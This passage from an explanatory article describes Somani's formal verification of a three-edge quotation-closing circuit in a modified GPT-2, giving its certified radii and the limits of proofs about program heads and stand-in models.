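5. It divides the margin by ‖u_y − u_t‖₁ to get the certified radius.

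The whole check took 66.61 seconds, of which the solver's own search took no measurable time.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | 640 prompts change for each removed edge |
| Robustness at ε = 0.01 | proven for every prompt |
| Certified radius | 0.01515 to 0.03640, median 0.02261 |

The 640 prompts that change are all the prompts of one type, so with any edge missing, the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt. Because the edges form a single chain, removing several of them has the same effect as removing only the last of them. So this circuit doesn't have the problem in the exclusive-or example, and no smaller part of it works. But a different circuit with two edges might work, such as one in which the program head reads the embedding directly.

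The smallest certified radius is about 5 per cent of 0.303, the typical spread of the full model's vectors near the output. The comparison is rough because the circuit's final vector contains the output of only one head and may be on a different scale.

Every step of this check is ordinary arithmetic on a listed prompt, and Somani accepts that running the circuit would be enough to compare its decisions with the program's. Exact fractions rule out rounding errors, and the radius covers infinitely many changes to the final vector. But the result applies only to the 1,280 listed prompts, and Somani records a counterexample that the solver found on a short artificial input outside the list.

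### What sparsemax contributed

In the 8,000-parameter model, sparsemax let the solver represent the heads' attention weights exactly, and there were few enough query-key products for the solver to handle.

At GPT-2 scale, those products made the circuit's heads intractable for the solver even though the model already used sparsemax. This agrees with Ataei's finding that the difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by the keys. Somani avoided this difficulty by replacing the query and key matrices with programs, so the final proof contains no sparsemax heads. The other 142 heads still use sparsemax, but they aren't in the circuit and the verifier never encodes them. Somani suggests that the method may therefore also work on ordinary softmax models, though he hasn't tested this.

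In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of softmax heads in GPT-2 and two larger models. When they replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. They accepted approximate matches, whereas Somani needed every decision to be right. Sparsemax may have made his search for programs easier, because a rule that selects one or two tokens is simpler than one that spreads weight over many, but this is a guess, since he has no softmax model for comparison.

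The query-key products also aren't a problem for every kind of proof. On a listed prompt, both factors are known numbers, and so are the products of weights and values. Somani's prompt-by-prompt method could therefore, in principle, compute a sparsemax head exactly. A softmax head would need bounds on its exponentials, but these are easy to make very tight for a single prompt. The arithmetic for the four properties on a fixed list would thus have been possible without the programs, but the programs let a person read the rule by which the head chooses a token.

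### What the circuit explains

The three-edge circuit is enough to produce the right decision on all 1,280 prompts, but the full model hardly depends on the circuit's attention head, because the backup route also produces the right decision on nearly all of them. Switching off the verified head would therefore barely affect how well the model closes quotations. The circuit explains one way the model can reach its answer, and the backup route is another, which nobody has verified.

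Without head 7.11, the circuit gets only 640 prompts right, no better than always giving the same answer. Removing the whole selected circuit from the full model does far more damage than removing the two heads, possibly because the backup route uses some of the same components. MLP 0 is a likely candidate because it processes every token before any later layer reads it.

A program can replace an attention head without changing the model's behaviour and still not capture what the head did. Hayes and colleagues found that, for the heads a model can most easily do without, replacing the head with a program has nearly the same effect on benchmark scores as deleting it. Head 9.0 is an example, because the model makes the same decisions on quotation marks whether the head is replaced with its program or deleted.

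The proof is also limited to a model that Somani altered. He doesn't claim that the original model contained a three-edge circuit or that its head 7.11 followed the program's rule. Other methods share this limitation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that formal work on circuits so far certifies how a model or circuit behaves, but doesn't identify one true circuit.

Somani also tried leaving the circuit unchanged and proving properties of a stand-in. He trained small ReLU networks to imitate two circuits from weight-sparse transformers, then used a solver to check whether a proposed program always agrees with each stand-in. The bracket program agreed with its stand-in throughout the bounded domain. The quotation-mark program had matched every example used to choose it, but the solver found that it disagrees with its stand-in on a three-token input, a double quotation mark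 between two exclamation marks.

A proof about a stand-in applies to the original only where the two agree. Somani could check that agreement over a small, bounded domain, but it is much harder to check for the stand-ins used to interpret large models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders and similar networks on five model families. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's autoencoder, only 27 per cent of the features on either list appeared on both in the worst layer. Part of the change may come from the model itself, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of these substitutions. But Ladner and Althoff also measured how far the stand-ins could differ from the model on such inputs, and the gap grew in later layers.

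Somani's program head avoids this particular problem because the calibrated model runs the program itself. An auditor who deployed that model could rely on the proof for the 1,280 prompts without checking whether the program faithfully copies something else. The drawbacks are that the language model is slightly worse and each behaviour needs a separate construction. So far Somani has completed only the one for quotation marks at this scale, and he plans to build a bracket circuit the same way next.
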